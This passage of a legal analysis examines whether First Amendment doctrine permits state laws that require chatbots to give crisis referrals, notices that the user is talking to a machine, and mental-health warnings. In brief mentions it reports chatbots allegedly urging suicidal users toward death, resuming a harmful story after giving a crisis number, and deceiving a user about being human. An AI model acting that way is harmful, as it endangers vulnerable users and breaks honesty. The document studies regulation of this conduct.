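The argument about adults is strongest against penalties for every forbidden sentence and against broad age checks. It is much weaker against a duty of reasonable care toward users who have told a chatbot that they plan to die. Under such a duty, an adult can still get a novel, an argument for assisted dying or a frank conversation about despair. He loses a chatbot that presses him to kill himself after he has said he might, and a court would need an unusually broad view of listeners' rights to reject the duty on that ground.

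## Laws that require warnings and crisis referrals

Many state laws require chatbot companies to show users a message, such as a crisis number or a reminder that the chatbot is a machine. These laws raise constitutional questions because the First Amendment limits a state's power to make private parties speak, as well as its power to restrict their speech. That limit applies even though the requirements seem milder than a ban on urging suicide, since they don't block any replies. NetChoice has sued four states over mental-health warnings on social media.

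### When a state may make a company speak

Compelled speech is a message that the law forces a private party to deliver. In *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), the Supreme Court held that public schools could not make pupils salute the flag. The First Amendment also protects against compelled statements of fact. North Carolina required professional fundraisers to tell potential donors what share of the money they had collected reached the charities. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Court struck down that requirement, reasoning that making someone say what he would have left out changes the content of his speech. Compelled speech therefore usually faces strict scrutiny.

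Without an exception, that rule would threaten the labels required on medicine bottles. The Supreme Court created one in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that women injured by a contraceptive device would owe no legal fees if they lost. Ohio disciplined him for not mentioning that they might still owe court costs, and the Court upheld that part of the discipline. Under *Zauderer*, a state may require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonably related to the state's interest and not unduly burdensome. This is close to the rational-basis test, which states nearly always pass.

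*National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018) limits the exception. California required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice saying that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion, and giving a telephone number. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the centres' own, and because abortion is a controversial topic.

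Unlicensed centres had to disclose in their advertising, in as many as 13 languages, that they were unlicensed. The Court thought this unduly burdensome because California's notice would crowd out the words on a billboard reading "Choose Life". But it did not question health and safety warnings "long considered permissible". The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Brief in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2026) relies on this passage.

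### Whether the exception reaches a chatbot

*Zauderer* involved an advertisement, and courts generally apply it only to commercial speech, which at its core is an offer to sell something. In doubtful cases, they consider three factors from *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983): whether the speech is an advertisement, whether it refers to a particular product, and whether the speaker has an economic motive. A crisis referral given to a user who says he wants to die seems to meet none of these factors. It sells nothing, it concerns a telephone line rather than the chatbot, and the company earns nothing by sending the user elsewhere.

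States can answer that a warning on a cigarette packet doesn't invite anyone to buy cigarettes either. In *Maryland Shall Issue v. Anne Arundel County* (2024), a federal appeals court upheld an ordinance requiring gun sellers to hand out pamphlets on gun safety and suicide prevention. The court treated the pamphlets as commercial speech linked to a sale, and as factual because they reported a correlation between access to guns and suicide without claiming that guns cause suicide. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office cites the decision for both points. A notice at the start of a chat resembles those pamphlets, but a referral in the middle of a user's hundredth conversation is further from any sale, even if the user pays for a subscription.

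People at the company write the text of a standard referral or notice, or copy it from the statute. A court could therefore treat that text as compelled speech even if the state had persuaded it that the model's replies are nobody's speech and the First Amendment doesn't cover them.

### New York's law on AI companions

New York enacted its first companion-chatbot law in May 2025, five months before California's SB 243. The New York law applies to users of any age. In October 2026, Governor Hochul signed a separate law for users under 18.

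*New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship. To qualify, the system must remember earlier interactions and preferences, ask unprompted questions about emotions, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. The law exempts systems that are "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. OpenAI could invoke that exemption for ChatGPT more easily than California's, which covers only bots used solely for such purposes. A family could reply that ChatGPT's memory and its questions about a user's feelings matter more than its marketing.

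New York requires every AI companion provided in the state to have a protocol "to take reasonable efforts for detecting and addressing" suicidal thoughts or self-harm that a user expresses. According to the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), the protocol must at least detect such expressions and refer the user to a crisis service, such as the 988 lifeline or a crisis text line. Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* notes that the law defines self-harm, but not what counts as an expression of it or what makes a protocol reasonable beyond the referral.

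The law also doesn't specify what the chatbot may write after a crisis referral. Gemini allegedly gave Jonathan Gavalas a crisis number and then returned to the story that was harming him. A company that allowed this would have met the duty to refer, but the state could still argue that it had not made reasonable efforts at "addressing" the danger.

The operator must also tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the beginning of an interaction and at least every three hours if it continues. The opening notice need not appear more than once a day. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, by seeking a court order and penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The penalties go into a suicide prevention fund. Unlike SB 243, the law doesn't give injured users a right to sue, although a family might cite a violation in a negligence claim.

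### The suits over warnings on social media

The social media cases are the best available guide to how courts will treat required messages about mental health.

| State | What the law requires | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Information for under-18s about how social media affects the brain and health | Blocked since November 2025 while the case continues |
| Minnesota | A state-written warning that every user must acknowledge at each visit | In force since July 2026, but the state agreed not to enforce it immediately; no known ruling |
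| California | Mental-health warning labels on social media platforms | Challenged in October 2026; no known ruling |
| New York | Warning labels on platforms that the state classes as addictive | Challenged in November 2026; no known ruling |

Colorado let platforms either design their own way of informing young users, guided by state standards, or use a pop-up. The pop-up would appear after a user had spent an hour on the platform in a day, or whenever they used it between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and would repeat at least every 30 minutes. Either way, the information had to be based on peer-reviewed research or on sources from a library that the state was assembling. Penalties could reach $20,000 per violation.

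Judge William Martínez blocked this part of the law in the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025). The state had argued that the whole relationship between a platform and its users is commercial, because users give their attention and data in exchange for the service. Martínez looked instead at the message itself and found that it was not an advertisement, concerned social media in general rather than one product, and went against the platforms' economic interests. The law still compelled companies to speak, even though it let them choose the wording.

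His point about economic interests is too broad. Sellers rarely profit from warning customers about their products, so by that reasoning a tobacco warning would not be commercial speech either. His point about the subject is stronger, because the effect of social media on young people's brains is disputed both scientifically and politically, and a platform's opinion on it is unlike a list of ingredients.

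Martínez then applied strict scrutiny. He accepted that Colorado had a compelling interest in telling young people about the risks, but found that the state could have encouraged platforms to give warnings voluntarily or provided the information itself. Colorado was already building its own library of research. It also had no evidence that the message would work better coming from the platforms.

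Minnesota's law also applies to adults. The warning label must list a suicide and crisis line, and it disappears only when the user leaves the site or "acknowledges the potential for harm" and continues (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, *Mental Health Warning Label*, 2025). NetChoice sued on 29 April 2026 and said the labels are "designed to block, burden, and browbeat" users (MPR News, 2026). SAVE, a Minnesota suicide-prevention charity, condemned the suit.

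Minnesota changed the label about a month later. An earlier version from the Minnesota Department of Health said that social media use "may negatively impact your mental health". The 1 June version, in the department's *Minnesota Social Media Mental Health Warning Label Guidelines* (2026), instead begins "Some studies have shown" and describes a link between heavy use and symptoms such as anxiety and depression. It also identifies the state as the source of the message.

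The new wording is easier to defend. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office concedes that research has not definitively proved that social media causes the harm, but argues that nobody can seriously dispute the correlation. NetChoice responds in its amended complaint that the topic is "highly controversial" and the subject of "intense scholarly and social debate", according to MediaPost's *NetChoice Presses Court To Block Minnesota Warning Label Law* (2026). Both can be right, since a statement about a controversial topic may still be true.

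Courts disagree about which of these matters under *Zauderer*. The federal appeals court that covers Texas has required both that the statement not be disputed in good faith and that it not be an integral part of a live political or moral debate. In the case that later produced the Supreme Court's ruling on age checks, that court blocked the health warnings Texas wanted on pornography sites, even though it treated them as commercial speech. Classifying a warning as commercial speech therefore doesn't guarantee that a court will uphold it.

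The attorney general's office told MPR News that it agreed not to enforce the law immediately, to give the court time. In August, Minnesota was still asking the judge to dismiss the suit, according to MediaPost's *Minnesota Presses Judge To Reject Challenge To Warning Label Mandate* (2026).

NetChoice brought the other two suits in the autumn. In California it is challenging AB 56, a 2025 law that it calls a back door to regulating online speech, according to Bilyk (2026) in *No 1st Amend exception for CA*. It sued New York on 13 November, objecting to "state-scripted" messages that discourage people from using websites (Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*). It cites the Colorado injunction in the New York suit, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*. That injunction is the only known decision so far in the four cases.

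### How a crisis referral differs from a warning

A warning label is a statement that the product may harm its users. Everyone sees the same text, whether or not they are at risk, and the state hopes that some people will use the product less. A crisis referral gives an individual user information about where to find help, after they have written something that suggests they need it, and makes no claim about the product.

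The referral is therefore easier to defend as factual and uncontroversial, since nobody disputes that 988 exists or what it is for. Martínez's objection that the state could deliver the message itself is also weaker against a referral. Colorado can use its schools to explain the risks of social media, but it can't reach a particular user when he describes a plan to kill himself, because only the chatbot company's software has his message.

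But *NIFLA* is an obstacle, because the notice California required in that case was also a referral, with a telephone number, to services that somebody else provided. A crisis referral likewise doesn't describe the company's own service, so a court that read *NIFLA* strictly could refuse to apply *Zauderer* even if the number is uncontroversial. A state would have to argue that the referral belongs with traditional safety warnings. That argument seems reasonable, because the referral responds to a danger that arises while someone is using the product, whereas the pregnancy centres in *NIFLA* had to advertise a service they existed to oppose.

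Minnesota's label combines a warning with a referral to the 988 crisis line. Joshua Stein, a child psychiatrist quoted by PrairieCare, particularly welcomed the referral. If the judge blocks the label because of the warning, that ruling alone will not decide whether a state can require the referral.

SB 243's crisis referral is fairly safe legally, but the law also requires operators to warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. That warning is closer to an opinion about the product, and a company could challenge it with the arguments that succeeded in Colorado.

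### Four duties

A safety law can require a company to deliver a message, forbid it from delivering one, or change how it runs its service. The table sorts four common duties into these categories and splits the last duty into two parts.

| Duty | Compels a message? | Restricts a message? | Regulates operation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis referral | Yes | Only if it replaces the reply | Yes, the detection of risk |
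| Notice that the user is talking to a machine | Yes | No | Barely |
| Publication of safety protocols | Yes | No | No |
| Ending the conversation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Alerting a person | Yes, to one recipient | No | Yes |

**The notice that the user is talking to a machine** is the easiest to defend. It is true, it describes the company's own product, and it prevents the kind of deception that Garcia alleged. New York's three-hour interval is also much less intrusive than Colorado's 30 minutes. A novelist writing a scene with a chatbot may find the reminder irritating, but it takes up one line and removes nothing from her scene. Even a court that refused to call the notice commercial speech might uphold it, because it is hard to think of a less restrictive way to give users this information.

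**A crisis referral requirement** would probably pass under *Zauderer*. Under strict scrutiny, the state has a compelling interest and, as the comparison with Colorado suggests, few other ways to reach the user in time. OpenAI already refers users to crisis services, so a legal duty to do so would add little burden, but the company could argue that voluntary referrals make the law unnecessary. The state could answer that a company can drop a voluntary practice at any time. The duty to detect risk is mostly a rule about software, although the software has to classify what users write.

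It is uncertain whether laws can require **publication of safety protocols**. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. It held that the reports were not commercial speech and that the requirement probably failed strict scrutiny. In another 2024 case, the same court blocked a California rule that made online businesses assess, in writing, the risks their services posed to children. It said the assessments forced companies to give "highly subjective opinions" about harmful content. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado relied on that ruling.

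California's duty to publish a suicide protocol can survive those decisions if judges treat a protocol as a description of the product. A company can state that its filter shows a crisis number when it detects certain messages without taking a position. A federal trial judge in California accepted a similar distinction in March 2026, when he treated a law requiring AI developers to publish summaries of their training data as a regulation of commercial speech. The annual child-safety risk assessments that California added in September are much more vulnerable to challenge, because they closely resemble the assessments that the Ninth Circuit blocked.

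New York might more easily defend such a rule in court. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, the federal appeals court for New York treated a neutral duty to disclose moderation policies as a regulation of commercial speech in *Volokh v. James* (2025), Eugene Volokh's challenge to a state law on hateful content.

A law that requires a chatbot to end a conversation restricts speech, since it stops both the chatbot from replying and the user from writing. If the law applies only when the subject is suicide, it targets content, and a company will argue for strict scrutiny. It could also leave a frightened person alone in a crisis. A narrower law could require the chatbot to stop only the role play or the harmful line of replies. That would still restrict speech, but the user could keep writing to the chatbot.

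**Alerting a person** involves a message, but the First Amendment is probably less of an obstacle than a chatbot company's limited information and the number of alerts. States already require teachers and doctors to report suspected child abuse. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient threatens someone may have to take steps to protect that person, for example by warning them. Those professionals usually know the person they are reporting and can ask another question first, while a chatbot company has a risk score and perhaps an email address. OpenAI's estimate implies that sending an alert for every user who shows explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent would mean more than a million alerts a week worldwide, before counting false alarms.

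Alerting a parent is easier to justify than calling the police about an adult, who may have told the chatbot because he didn't want anyone else to know. But an alert could endanger some children if the parent is the cause of their distress. Neither SB 243 nor New York's 2025 law expressly requires a company to end a conversation or alert anyone, though a regulator could read the word "addressing" in New York's law to require more than giving the user a crisis line's number.

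### Whether referrals help

How much proof a state needs depends on which test the court applies. Under *Zauderer*, a sensible reason to think a referral helps is probably enough. Under intermediate scrutiny, the Supreme Court has let states rely on studies, anecdotes, history and "simple common sense". Strict scrutiny requires more, and California's evidence fell short in *Brown*.

The lawsuits provide little of that proof, because OpenAI's count of the referrals Adam Raine received doesn't show how other users responded. California's annual reports won't settle the question either, since they will count referrals, not calls to a crisis line.

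A randomised trial by Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, published in 2019, tested a way to increase the use of crisis services among users of Koko, a peer-support app. Koko's software identified posts that suggested a crisis and offered the writers referrals. Only about 22% of these users said they were very likely to use one, and a common reason for reluctance was that they just wanted to chat. The researchers gave a randomly chosen group a short automated exchange about their reasons for reluctance. Among the roughly 41% of participants who answered a follow-up several hours later, use of crisis services was 23% higher in the group that received the exchange.

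The trial has clear limits because it relied on self-reports, most participants didn't answer the follow-up, and it measured use of services rather than deaths or suicide attempts. Koko also differed from a companion chatbot that has talked to someone every night for months. But the reluctance the trial found is likely to matter even more with a chatbot, since a user who just wants to chat can already do that with the chatbot.

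A law that requires only a crisis number is the easiest to defend in court, but the trial suggests that more people would use the number if the chatbot also discussed their reasons for not calling. Requiring that conversation would compel much more speech, and the state would need better evidence to justify it.
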